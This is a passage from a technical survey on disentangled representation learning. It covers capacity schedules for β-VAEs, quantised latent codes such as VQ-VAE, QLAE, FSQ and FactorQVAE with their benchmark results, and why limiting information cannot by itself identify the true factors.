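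The true-factor experiment doesn't test whether a model can find the factors, because the experimenters supplied them. For the trained β-VAE, the only evidence in the paper is pictures of latent traversals. To make one, the researchers encode an image, move a single latent from −3 to 3 while holding the others fixed, and look at the decoder's output. On a coloured version of dSprites, separate latents changed vertical position, horizontal position, scale, shape and rotation, three more changed colour, and the last two had no effect. On pictures of chairs, latents changed features such as viewing angle, size and leg style. Burgess and colleagues called the disentangling on dSprites very robust, but they reported no disentanglement scores or results across seeds.

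### Leakage into new latents

The objective constrains only the total rate, so the nats added by raising the limit C need not go to new factors, and a factor that already has a latent can spread into another one. Wu and Wang raised this objection and added that a very large C entangles the code again.

Wu and colleagues named the problem information diffusion and looked for it in the target-C model on dSprites. Every 10,000 steps, they recorded the share of each factor's entropy that the best single latent captured. The share for scale fell after 50,000 steps, which would not happen if new capacity only added information. They also tuned the final C for the highest MIG and arrived at 5 nats for dSprites. At that level the true-factor model had encoded only position, whereas the method is meant to bring in the later factors too.

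### Opening latents in stages

One remedy is to control which latents can receive the new capacity. Jeong and Song (2019), in *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement*, gave each latent its own β in a method called CascadeVAE. Every latent starts with a β of 10, which keeps it nearly silent. On dSprites, one more latent switches to a β of about 1 every 20,000 steps. Their argument rests on an identity that holds for diagonal posteriors:

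information in latents 1 to i = information in latents 1 to i−1 + information in latent i − overlap between the two

A newly opened latent therefore adds the most information when it does not repeat what the earlier latents encode. The overlap between each latent and the earlier ones, summed over all latents, equals the total correlation, so the procedure penalises total correlation without estimating it.

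CascadeVAE was evaluated with Kim and Mnih's score, which holds one factor fixed across a batch of images, finds the latent that varies least, and checks how reliably that latent identifies the factor. Over ten seeds on dSprites, the best β-VAE averaged 74.4 out of 100, CascadeVAE with continuous latents 81.7, and FactorVAE 82.2. Adding a discrete latent with three values raised CascadeVAE to 91.3, compared with 80.7 for the discrete latent without the staged opening. Staging therefore added about 7 points without the discrete latent and 11 with it. However, part of the 91.3 comes from giving the discrete latent three values, the number of shapes in dSprites.

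Opening the latents in stages does not protect what the first ones have learned, because they share an encoder with the rest and keep training at a low β. In Wu and colleagues' runs, the continuous version of CascadeVAE also leaked, and its disentanglement scores dropped sharply early in training. Their method, DEFT, splits the latents into groups, each with a separate encoder, and trains one group per stage. The current group's encoder learns at full speed and the others at a tenth of it. β drops at each stage, from 70 to 30, 12 and then 4 on dSprites. When they froze the other encoders completely, the code stopped gaining information, and raising their learning rates above a tenth brought the leakage back.

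The β values come from a measurement. For each factor, Wu and colleagues varied that factor alone while lowering β from 200 to 1, and noted the β at which information first got through. This is the counterpart of the variance threshold in the linear example, and measuring it requires labels. They then trained 50 models per method and counted as a failure any model with a MIG below 0.1:

| Failures (%) | DEFT | β-VAE | β-TCVAE | Target C | CascadeVAE (continuous) |
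|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Color (dSprites with random colour) | 0 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Scream (dSprites with a noisy background) | 12 | 12 | 26 | 80 | 25 |
| SmallNORB (objects seen from many angles) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

DEFT fails least often on average, but it fails more often than three of its rivals on dSprites and at least as often as a plain β-VAE on Scream. On Scream and SmallNORB the thresholds of different factors overlap, so no β lets in one factor while keeping the others out. Training in stages can separate factors only if their thresholds already differ. For unlabelled pictures of chairs, Wu and colleagues picked the stages by eye, from the points where information began to grow faster, and they concede that a person still has to make this choice.

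### Steering β by feedback

A different complaint concerns γ. With a weight of 100 or 1000, the KL term dominates training and reconstruction suffers. Shao, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *ControlVAE*, kept the rising target but let a feedback controller, of the kind that regulates industrial machinery, adjust an ordinary β at every step:

β = Kp ÷ (1 + exp(e)) − Ki × (sum of all errors so far) + βmin

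Here e is the target minus the measured KL. β rises when the KL is above the target, because e is then negative, and falls when the KL is below it. For disentangling, Kp was 0.01, Ki 0.001 and βmin 1. The first term cannot exceed 0.01, so nearly all the change in β comes from the running sum. For example, if the KL stays 2 nats above the target for 1,000 steps, β rises by 2. With a final target of 18 nats, β was high at first and settled at about 1.8.

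Averaged over five seeds on dSprites, ControlVAE reached a MIG of 0.563 with a target of 16 nats and 0.543 with 18. The fixed penalty, with a weight of 100, scored 0.514, and FactorVAE scored 0.563. The gain over the fixed penalty is about 0.05 at 16 nats, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. The ControlVAE models also reconstructed better than both baselines. In the plotted run, the model learned position and scale first, as in the true-factor experiment, but it learned orientation before shape, so the end of the sequence is evidently less stable than the beginning.

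ControlVAE's scores fall as the target rises, and Shao, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *DynamicVAE*, blamed sudden changes in β, which let several factors in at once. Their version starts β at 150, smooths the measured KL over five steps, and raises the target by 0.15 nats every 6,000 steps. Reaching 20 nats takes about 780,000 steps at this pace, a tenth of the speed of Burgess and colleagues' schedule. They scored each method with a variant of MIG, over five seeds on dSprites:

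| Method | Horizontal position | Vertical position | Shape | Scale | Orientation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamicVAE | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| FactorVAE | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| ControlVAE (20 nats) | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Target C (γ = 100) | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| β-VAE (β = 4) | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
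| VAE | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The target-C objective scored far higher than a β-VAE with β = 4. No method captured orientation, the factor that the true-factor model encoded last. Removing any one of DynamicVAE's three refinements lowered its score by 0.01 to 0.02, about one standard deviation.

DynamicVAE ended training with β below 1 and reconstructed about as well as an ordinary VAE. Its disentanglement score held steady while reconstruction improved, so a tight limit may be needed only while the latents are aligning with separate factors. But in both comparisons the controlled model only matched FactorVAE, which has no schedule. The clear benefit of feedback is better reconstruction at the same level of disentanglement.

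A schedule can also act on the encoder's outputs, μ and log σ², instead of the KL term. *Unsupervised learning of acquisition variability in structural connectomes via hybrid latent space* (2026), a study of maps of the brain's wiring, drops the target and multiplies both outputs by a factor λ that grows during training. At λ = 0 the latent is pure noise and its rate is zero, whatever the encoder computes. The scaling also stops the encoder's raw outputs from drifting to extreme values while the KL penalty is weak.

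### Tightening instead of loosening

*Variational Autoencoders with Decremental Information Bottleneck for Disentanglement* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2023) introduces DeVAE, which trains a loose code with β = 1 and a tight code with β = 40 at the same time, instead of loosening the limit during training. The encoder computes the means and noise levels of the loose code. The tight code is the same set of latents, with each mean and each noise level multiplied by its own learned positive number. One decoder reconstructs the image from either code, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses. Rescaling a latent cannot mix it with another, so any alignment that the tight code forces on the latents carries over to the loose code.

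An ablation on dSprites, with a third code at β = 10, supports this reasoning. The loose code had a MIG of 0.35 when the links could only rescale latents and 0.24 when they could also mix them. Over ten seeds, two-code DeVAE matched DynamicVAE's separation but not its reconstruction:

| | dSprites MIG | dSprites error | Shapes3D MIG | Shapes3D error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeVAE | 0.34 | 48.3 | 0.53 | 46.8 |
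| DynamicVAE | 0.35 | 19.3 | 0.54 | 31.0 |
| β-VAE (β = 6) | 0.17 | 48.8 | 0.42 | 35.0 |

DeVAE avoided the leakage. Its latents gained information fairly steadily, while DynamicVAE's lost a good deal at around 300,000 steps. DynamicVAE scored just as well at the end, though, so the leakage seems to have done little harm. DeVAE also still requires choosing a limit. With codes at β = 1 and 10 only, its MIG on dSprites fell to 0.16, and the β of 40 came from DEFT's thresholds, which Wu, Wang and colleagues had measured with labels.

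### Adding a penalty on dependence

The target-C term remains in use, sometimes for other purposes. *Proto-LeakNet* (2025), a system that attributes synthetic face images to their source, raises C linearly to prevent posterior collapse, in which latents ignore the input and carry no information. Schedules and penalties on total correlation had reached similar scores separately, so the natural next step was to combine them. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, did so in a model called bfVAE, which minimises

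distortion + β × |KL − C| + γ × total correlation

C again rises from zero to a set value. C is the target number of nats for the code, β controls how strictly the objective enforces that target, and γ controls how strongly it discourages dependence between the latents. With C and γ at zero the model is a β-VAE, and with C at zero and β at 1 it is FactorVAE.

Most of their tests used tables of numbers instead of images. Two synthetic tables had known factors, with 4 factors behind the 15 columns of one and 6 behind the 100 columns of the other. On the smaller table, bfVAE scored 0.99 on Kim and Mnih's measure, against 0.90 for FactorVAE and 0.89 for a β-VAE. On the larger one, bfVAE and FactorVAE both scored 1.00 and the β-VAE scored 0.77. bfVAE differed from FactorVAE mainly in its lower reconstruction error, which was 0.75 against 2.13 on the smaller table and 0.39 against 1.28 on the larger.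 Much of that gap probably comes from the weight on the KL term. On the smaller table, the weight was 0.05 for bfVAE and 1 for FactorVAE, and the β-VAE, with a weight of 0.03, had the lowest error of the three (0.64).

The comparison leaves out a model with the target but no dependence penalty, which would be the most informative baseline, so we can't tell what combining the two adds. For real data without known factors, Lang and colleagues devised an index from 0 to 1 that is higher when the latents overlap less in the features they affect. On CelebA, bfVAE scored 0.12 and FactorVAE 0.05, both low. Lang and colleagues also set C separately for each data set, from 2 nats for tabular data on white wines to 125 for CelebA, 2.5 times the target Burgess and colleagues used for it.

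## Limiting information by quantising the code

A VAE's training loss penalises every nat of information that its code carries, and someone has to choose the weight of that penalty. Quantising the code, which means rounding each latent to one of a few values, instead sets a hard maximum on the information the code can carry.

### The bit count

A code with n latents and q allowed values for each latent has qⁿ states, so it carries at most

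n × log₂ q bits

The list of allowed values is called the codebook. Its entries can also be vectors. A latent restricted to K vectors carries at most log₂ K bits, however many numbers each vector contains.

Most of the encoders below add no noise, so an image always gets the same code, and the information in the code equals the code's entropy. With a prior that makes all K codes equally likely, the KL term is log K for every image. Because training cannot change this constant, *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) drops the term from its loss. The information in the code is at most log K and can be far below it. The difference is the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior.

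### Vector quantisation

Van den Oord and colleagues called their model the VQ-VAE, for vector-quantised variational autoencoder. In its simplest form, a training step runs as follows.

1. The encoder outputs a vector e.
2. The program finds the codebook vector c that is nearest to e.
3. The decoder receives c and rebuilds the image.
4. The program computes the loss and adjusts the encoder, the decoder and the codebook:

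loss = −log p(x|c) + |sg(e) − c|² + w × |e − sg(c)|²

The letters sg stand for "stop-gradient" and mark a quantity that the update treats as a constant. The middle term therefore moves only the codebook vector, towards the encoder's output. The last term, the commitment loss, moves only the encoder's output, towards the codebook vector. Without this loss, the encoder's outputs could keep growing faster than the codebook vectors can follow. Van den Oord and colleagues set w to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 gave similar results.

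Step 2 interferes with learning because a small change in e usually leaves the nearest vector unchanged, so the gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to e is zero. The straight-through gradient avoids this problem by computing the gradient of the loss with respect to c and applying it to e as if no rounding had taken place. Suppose a codebook holds the numbers −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and the encoder outputs 0.30. The nearest value is 0.5. If a smaller number would improve the reconstruction, the update lowers the encoder's output, say to 0.24, and on the next pass the nearest value is 0.

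A photograph needs more than one code, so van den Oord and colleagues represented each 128 × 128 pixel picture with a 32 × 32 array of codes, using a codebook of 512 vectors. Each code carries at most 9 bits, so the array takes 9,216 bits, compared with 393,216 for the original picture. The reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier. They also compressed frames of a 3D game environment into three codes, or 27 bits. Those reconstructions kept the layout of the room and the nearby walls but not the original textures, which the decoder filled in. As in a β-VAE with a low rate, the few available bits encoded whatever affects many pixels. These results are evidence about which information survives, but not about whether different codes hold different factors.

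A model may also leave much of a large codebook unused. Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*, trained image models with codebooks of different sizes. With vector quantisation, the models used no more than about 1,024 entries even when the codebook was larger, so less than half were in use once it had more than 2,048. When entries go unused, the nominal bit count overstates the code's real capacity.

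### A separate scalar codebook for each latent

In the quantised-latent autoencoder (QLAE), Hsu and colleagues replaced the VQ-VAE's list of vectors with a separate codebook of ten single numbers for each latent. These numbers start out evenly spaced between −0.5 and 0.5 and change during training. The encoder outputs one number per latent, which the model rounds to the nearest entry in that latent's codebook. The loss has the same three parts as in the VQ-VAE, but the two codebook terms have a weight of only 0.01. Hsu and colleagues found that single numbers stray from their codebook less than long vectors do, so a small weight is enough, and it leaves the model freer to rearrange its code during training. The weights from the VQ-VAE paper brought little or no improvement.

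The method also uses unusually strong weight decay. At every update, the optimiser slightly shrinks all the encoder and decoder weights, so a weight stays large only if reconstruction depends on it. This pushes the encoder and decoder towards simple functions.

### Fixed values

Mentzer and colleagues simplified the scheme further. Finite scalar quantisation squashes each encoder output e into a fixed range and rounds it to a whole number. For an odd number of levels L,

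z = round(⌊L/2⌋ × tanh(e))

where ⌊L/2⌋ is L/2 rounded down and tanh is a function that squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With five levels, z is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. An encoder output of 0.8 becomes 0.66 after tanh and 1.33 after scaling, and it rounds to 1. The allowed values never move, so the model needs no codebook terms in its loss. The straight-through gradient and the reconstruction error do all the work, and spreading images over more codes reduces that error. With 16,384 possible codes, the model used almost all of them.

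| | Vector quantisation (VQ-VAE) | Latent quantisation (QLAE) | Finite scalar quantisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program rounds | a vector | each latent separately | each latent separately |
| Allowed values | learned list of vectors | learned list of numbers for each latent | fixed, evenly spaced numbers |
| Loss besides reconstruction | codebook and commitment terms | the same two terms, at weight 0.01 | none |
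| Maximum information | log₂ K bits per vector | log₂ q bits per latent | log₂ L bits per latent |

### Why a grid might line up with the factors

Suppose size and colour each take ten values. A codebook of 100 vectors can represent every combination, but its entries need not be related to one another. Entry 37 may stand for a small red object and entry 38 for a large blue one, and the decoder can memorise what each entry represents. Changing entry 37 during training affects only the images assigned to it.

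Two latents with ten values each also give 100 codes, but arranged in a 10 × 10 grid. Each value appears in ten codes, so when training moves a value, all ten codes move together. Hsu and colleagues argue that this pushes the model to give a value the same meaning wherever it appears. For example, the decoder would have to learn an exception if the third value of the first latent meant "small" for red objects and "large" for blue ones.

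Rounding also rules out some mixtures of factors. If size and colour each run from 0 to 9, their sum takes 19 different values, from 0 to 18, and their difference also takes 19. A latent with ten values cannot represent either in full, so the code cannot store the sum in one latent and the difference in another without losing information. The grid of rounded values favours the true axes over rotated ones, as the diagonal posterior does in a VAE.

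The grid does not rule out every mixture. For example, one latent could hold the last digit of size plus colour, and the other could hold colour. Each takes ten values, and together they determine both factors. The first latent does not identify either factor on its own, since a 3 may mean size 3 with colour 0 or size 2 with colour 1. The only drawback of this code is that the decoder has to undo the wrap-around. The grid also allows a code that stores serial numbers. Shapes3D has 480,000 images, so six latents with ten values each could store a serial number for every image. Strong weight decay matters because it penalises the decoders that such codes require.

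Mentzer and colleagues found no evidence that individual codes in their image models stood for fixed visual concepts, whether the codes came from a list of vectors or from a grid. They looked at whole codes for patches of photographs, each a combination of several numbers, and photographs have no known list of factors to compare with. The result is therefore weak evidence about the single latents of a QLAE, but it suggests that a grid alone is not enough to give codes fixed meanings.

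### What QLAE achieved

Hsu and colleagues tested QLAE on four datasets, with twice as many latents as factors. For each method and dataset, they tuned one setting on two seeds and then trained with five new seeds. For QLAE, that setting was the weight decay strength. The table gives InfoM next to the bit counts.

| | Bits needed | Bits QLAE allows | Plain autoencoder | β-VAE | VQ-VAE | QLAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
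| Shapes3D | 18.9 | 39.9 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| MPI3D | 18.8 | 46.5 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Falcor3D | 17.8 | 46.5 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D | 19.5 | 59.8 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Mean | | | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.76 |

QLAE also has the highest mean D score from DCI, at 0.59, against 0.37 for the β-VAE and 0.12 for the plain autoencoder. On Falcor3D, where QLAE and the β-VAE tie on InfoM, QLAE has the higher D score (0.50 against 0.32). QLAE is less compact than the β-VAE, with a mean InfoC of 0.50 against 0.55, as expected for a model that has spare latents and no penalty for using them.

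QLAE's reconstruction was mostly no worse than the plain autoencoder's. The exception was Shapes3D, the dataset with the best InfoM, where QLAE's squared error was about 2.8 times as high. This gap disappeared without weight decay.

Hsu and colleagues also applied quantisation to a generative adversarial network, and the mean InfoM improved from 0.50 to 0.63. In this model, a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones, and an encoder learns to recover the code used to generate each image.

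They then removed QLAE's ingredients one at a time. These are means over the four datasets:

| | InfoM | D |
|---|---|---|
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| One codebook shared by all latents | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| No weight decay | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Vectors instead of numbers (VQ-VAE with weight decay) | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Rounding without weight decay raises InfoM from 0.40 to 0.63, and adding weight decay raises it by another 0.13. Weight decay helps only in combination with rounding, since Hsu and colleagues also tuned it for the plain autoencoder, which still scored 0.40. Sharing one codebook made almost no difference on Shapes3D (0.96 against 0.95) and lowered the score by 0.07 to 0.13 on the other datasets. The VQ-VAE with weight decay comes fairly close to QLAE on InfoM and beats it on Falcor3D. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to scoring the VQ-VAE on which codebook entry each latent was assigned,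 rather than on the long vectors that the decoder receives.

### The cap is loose

QLAE's code can hold far more information than is needed to identify an image, so a shortage of bits cannot fully explain its success. Shapes3D has six factors, so QLAE uses 12 latents with 10 possible values each, for a capacity of 12 × log₂ 10 = 39.9 bits. Identifying one of the 480,000 images takes 18.9 bits, which leaves about two million codes for every image. On Isaac3D, the capacity is three times the number of bits needed. Part of the effect must therefore come from the layout of the code and from the weight decay.

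The cap on each latent is much tighter. A latent with ten values can carry at most 3.3 bits. Shapes3D has three factors with ten values and one with 15, and no latent can hold two complete factors, because even the two with the fewest values have 4 × 8 = 32 combinations. The same is true of Falcor3D and Isaac3D, where the smallest numbers of combinations are 30 and 12. On MPI3D, however, one latent can hold two complete factors, because camera height and background colour have only 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, and object size and object shape have only eight. QLAE's InfoM is lowest on MPI3D, which fits the explanation but does not prove it, since the other autoencoders also do badly on this dataset of real photographs.

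### Tripod

*Tripod*, by Hsu and colleagues, combines finite scalar quantisation with two penalties, one on dependence between latents and one on interaction between them. Each latent takes one of 12 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1.

The dependence penalty is the total correlation from the β-TCVAE, adapted to a code without noise. Total correlation compares smooth probability distributions, but a rounded code is a set of isolated points. The program therefore places a small bell curve on each code in a batch of 64 images, sums the curves, and compares the result with the distribution that independent latents would give. The curve's width in each direction scales with the spread of that latent, so the model cannot lower the penalty by rescaling.

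The interaction penalty acts on the decoder. For two latents i and j, let Hᵢⱼ be the second derivative of a decoder output with respect to both, which measures how much the effect of one depends on the value of the other. With σᵢ as the spread of latent i, the penalty is

(sum of (Hᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)² over pairs with i ≠ j) ÷ (sum of (Hᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ)² over all pairs)

If the decoder's output were the ball's position in the earlier example, Hᵢⱼ would be zero for horizontal and vertical coordinates but not for distance and direction. The division matters because, in earlier versions of the penalty, a model could lower the penalty just by stretching its latents, which shrinks all its second derivatives.

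These are means over the same four datasets, with three seeds per setting:

| | InfoM | D |
|---|---|---|
| Tripod | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Without the interaction penalty | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Without the dependence penalty | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| With 144 values per latent instead of 12 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| The three ideas in their original forms | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| QLAE | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Tripod scores 0.78 against QLAE's 0.68, a gain of 0.10. This is a fairer comparison than one with the 0.76 in QLAE's own paper, because all the models here share one code base and the same networks. Tripod needs about 2.5 times as much computing time per training step, and nearly all of the increase comes from the interaction penalty. Every method's score comes from the checkpoint with the best InfoM, and finding it requires labels, so all the scores in the table are somewhat optimistic.

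Finer rounding lowered InfoM more than removing either penalty did. With 144 values, InfoM fell on every dataset, from 0.94 to 0.69 on Shapes3D and from 0.84 to 0.57 on Isaac3D. The code did not lose information about the factors. On MPI3D, a linear model predicted them better from the finer code (an InfoE of 0.97 against 0.84), but the information was spread less neatly across the latents.

Going from 12 to 144 values doubles the bits per latent from 3.6 to 7.2 and, on Shapes3D, the total from 43 to 86. Since 43 bits is already more than twice what the images need, a shortage of total bits is unlikely to explain the drop. A latent with 144 values, however, can hold almost any two factors of Shapes3D at once. Hsu and colleagues kept the penalty weights they had tuned for 12 values, which weakens the test because new weights might recover part of the loss. They conclude that the degree of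 quantisation needs careful setting, and suggest starting with too little capacity and raising it until reconstruction stops improving much.

### One shared codebook

Baykal, Kandemir and Unal (2024), in *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders*, argue against giving every latent its own codebook of the same size. A codebook of ten values, for example, is too small for an orientation with 40 settings and larger than needed for a shape with three. In their model, FactorQVAE, all the latents share one codebook of 64 numbers, and training determines which latent uses which part of it. On Isaac3D, the latents for lighting direction, which has six settings, used more of the codebook than the latent for wall colour, which has four.

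FactorQVAE also brings back noise. The encoder picks a codebook entry at random, with nearer entries more likely, so the KL is no longer constant and the model has a β to set. A penalty on total correlation, computed as in FactorVAE, completes the loss. The scores below are for single datasets, with D in brackets:

| InfoM (D) | Shapes3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.62 (0.56) | 0.49 (0.45) | 0.39 (0.36) |
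| FactorVAE | 0.61 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.51) | 0.40 (0.20) |
| QLAE | 0.71 (0.91) | 0.52 (0.57) | 0.31 (0.36) |
| FactorQVAE without the penalty | 0.69 (0.73) | 0.51 (0.56) | 0.31 (0.34) |
| FactorQVAE | 0.84 (0.86) | 0.68 (0.59) | 0.33 (0.46) |

The penalty helps a quantised code in all six comparisons, as it does in Tripod. The comparison between FactorQVAE and QLAE is harder to interpret because QLAE falls far short of its original results on Isaac3D and MPI3D. Baykal and colleagues do not list weight decay, one of QLAE's two components, among its settings, so they may have left it out.

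In one variant of the model, the encoder learned the probabilities of the codebook entries directly. InfoM on Isaac3D rose to 0.86, the highest in the study, but the reconstruction error was eight times that of FactorQVAE. Baykal and colleagues attribute this to posterior collapse. Comparisons should include reconstruction because a code that leaves out much of the image can easily score well on InfoM.

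Their most informative experiment varies the codebook on Shapes3D:

| Codebook | Bits per latent | InfoM | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 numbers | 5 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 64 numbers | 6 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 128 numbers | 7 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 64 vectors of 8 numbers | 6 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| 64 vectors of 16 numbers | 6 | 0.51 | 0.75 |

Baykal and colleagues consider the model resistant to changes in codebook size. This is true of D, but InfoM drops by 0.16 between 64 and 128 numbers, and by 0.18 in the model without the penalty, in line with the finer-rounding result in *Tripod*. They attribute the poor scores of vectors to the greater information capacity of a longer code, but by bit count, 64 vectors allow exactly as many codes as 64 numbers. The cap was therefore the same when the score dropped from 0.84 to 0.59, which is evidence that the layout of the code matters separately from its capacity. A vector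 gives the decoder eight free coordinates for each entry, and the entries no longer have to lie in order along a line.

### Repeat tests

In 2026, Velasquez Olivera, Thomas and Saad ran QLAE on its original four datasets for *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations*, with five seeds and 1.5 latents per factor instead of two. They were testing a quantised code of their own, which packs everything into one long vector. Each of its m slots combines a fixed random vector, acting as a label, with a value vector from a codebook of k entries, and the code is the sum of all the slots. To read a slot, the model reverses the combination with that slot's label, cleans up the result with a small network and rounds it to the nearest codebook entry. Two limits then apply to the information in the code, and the smaller one counts:

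m × log k, and m × (d/2) × log(1 + 1/m)

where d is the length of the vector. The left-hand limit is the usual count for a quantised code. The other exists because the slots interfere with each other when the model reads them. As m grows it levels off at d/2 nats, so beyond some point extra slots add interference and hardly any capacity.

Their model had a mean InfoM of 0.68, against 0.65 for QLAE, 0.57 for a VQ-VAE and 0.54 for a β-VAE. The lead over QLAE is small, and QLAE did better on MPI3D (0.56 against 0.51). On Falcor3D the β-VAE scored highest, at 0.64. The VQ-VAE had a slightly higher D than QLAE (0.62 against 0.59), although it was far behind in the original study. The evidence that rounding the code helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that a grid works better than a list of vectors.

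Four groups of experiments now compare QLAE with VAEs that limit information by noise. The table sets QLAE against the best such VAE in each, averaged over datasets:

| | InfoM, QLAE | InfoM, best VAE | D, QLAE | D, best VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test (2023) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Tripod comparison (2024) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| FactorQVAE comparison (2024, three datasets) | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
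| Holographic comparison (2026) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.31 |

QLAE is ahead on D every time, by 0.11 to 0.28. On InfoM its lead shrinks in every repeat and disappears in one. Quantising seems to help, but less than it appeared to in the first results, and how much it helps depends on the networks, the number of latents and the tuning.

### Discrete factors in the benchmarks

The results give some support to the concern that discrete benchmark factors favour a discrete code. QLAE, which uses ten values, did best on Shapes3D, where three factors have exactly ten values.

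A latent does not need exactly as many values as the factor it encodes. Tripod scored 0.94 on Shapes3D with 12 values per latent, and FactorQVAE scored 0.84 with 64 values shared across latents. When a factor has more values than a latent can take, as with the 40 positions of the robot arm in MPI3D, QLAE spreads the factor over several latents. This lowers compactness but need not lower modularity.

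A truly continuous factor would be a harder test. Rounding an evenly distributed quantity to ten levels leaves a typical error of about 3% of its range. To do better, the model needs a second latent for the remainder, much as a number needs a units digit after the tens digit. The units digit jumps from 9 back to 0 whenever the tens digit goes up, so a small movement of the object can produce a large change in the code, and a decoder under strong weight decay may not easily learn to handle such jumps. Hsu and colleagues call for benchmarks with continuous factors, but the three later comparisons all reused the same datasets. Theorists have also studied when data determine their factors up to rounding. *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) presents Cliff, a method that relies on abrupt jumps in the data that line up with the factors. Cliff reached a D of 0.80 on Shapes3D, where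 those jumps are not pronounced.

### The missing explanation

Hsu and colleagues write of QLAE that "we do not understand why our method performs as well as it does". They suggest examining how the model distributes images over its code and how weight decay changes that distribution. Velasquez Olivera and colleagues offer a partial theory for their model. They prove that its slots are nearly independent when the vectors are long, and argue that a model can reach its maximum capacity only if the slots do not repeat each other. But a model with twice the capacity it needs does not have to reach the maximum.

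The ablations favour a different account, in which a tight limit on the information in each latent keeps it from encoding more than one whole factor, and a simple decoder discourages scrambled codes. None of these studies varied the bits per latent while keeping the total constant. A model with six latents of 100 values each has exactly as many possible codes as one with twelve latents of ten values each, 39.9 bits in both cases. If separation depends on the total, the two models should separate the factors of Shapes3D about equally well. If it depends on the limit per latent, the six-latent model should do clearly worse, even though it has one latent for each factor.

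## Why a limit on information does not by itself identify the factors

For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets of independent quantities mix all the factors together and describe exactly the same data. Independence is therefore not enough to recover sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture, as Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) extended the result to disentangling. Limiting the information in the code does not help, because encoding the mixed quantities takes exactly as many nats as encoding the true factors.

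### A mixed code that fits equally well

Suppose two factors s₁ and s₂ are independent and each is standard normal. Rotating them by 45° gives

t₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and t₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

Both new quantities have variance 1, and because they are jointly normal and uncorrelated, they are independent. The pair t therefore has the same distribution as the pair s, yet each t depends on both factors. Given any decoder that draws pictures from s, we can add a first step that converts t back to s. The new decoder draws the same pictures from t with the same frequencies, so no one can tell from the pictures alone which pair produced them.

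The trick also works for factors that are not normally distributed. If both factors are evenly distributed between 0 and 1, the construction of Locatello and colleagues takes three steps, shown here for the values 0.9 and 0.5.

1. Replace each value with the point on the normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. This turns 0.9 into 1.28 and 0.5 into 0.
2. Rotate the pair by 45°, which gives 0.91 and 0.91.
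3. Convert each number back to the share of the normal curve below it, which gives 0.82 and 0.82.

The two new numbers are again independent and evenly distributed between 0 and 1. If the second factor rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the first stays fixed, the new pair moves from (0.82, 0.82) to (0.86, 0.77), so both numbers change. Any rotation angle that is not a multiple of 90° works equally well, so there are infinitely many such pairs. The theorem states that, for two or more independent factors with any probability density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the factors unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one almost everywhere. A learning method trained only on pictures must return the same code whether the original factors s or the new factors t are the true ones, so it is wrong in at least one of the two cases.

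The rate does not distinguish the two codes either. Applying the map to every posterior turns a VAE that encodes s into one that encodes t. KL divergence does not change when the same invertible map acts on both distributions, and this map leaves the prior unchanged, so the rate is the same. The distortion is also the same, because the decoder undoes the map. This holds for every β and every target C, so tightening the limit removes the same amount of detail from both codes.

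Rounded codes have the same problem. Suppose size and colour are independent and each takes the values 0 to 9 equally often. One latent could store the last digit of size plus colour, and another the last digit of size plus twice the colour. The two latents are independent, take ten values each and together determine both factors. Storing them takes about 6.6 bits, the same as storing size and colour.

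### What breaks the tie

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem does not account for any structure that real generative processes may have, so some models may still recover the true factors in practice. For this to happen, the model must be biased towards some solutions over others, and the data must be such that those solutions are the true ones.

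A VAE does favour some codes over others. Its diagonal posterior usually rules out the mixed code, whose noise would be correlated across latents, and this causes the PCA-like alignment described earlier. The mixed code also needs a decoder that undoes the mixing before generating the image, which may be harder to learn for a network of limited size or one trained with weight decay. Both tendencies favour directions that stand out in the pixels. Whether those directions are the factors depends on the images, and two groups tested this by changing the images while keeping the factors the same.

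### Small changes to the images

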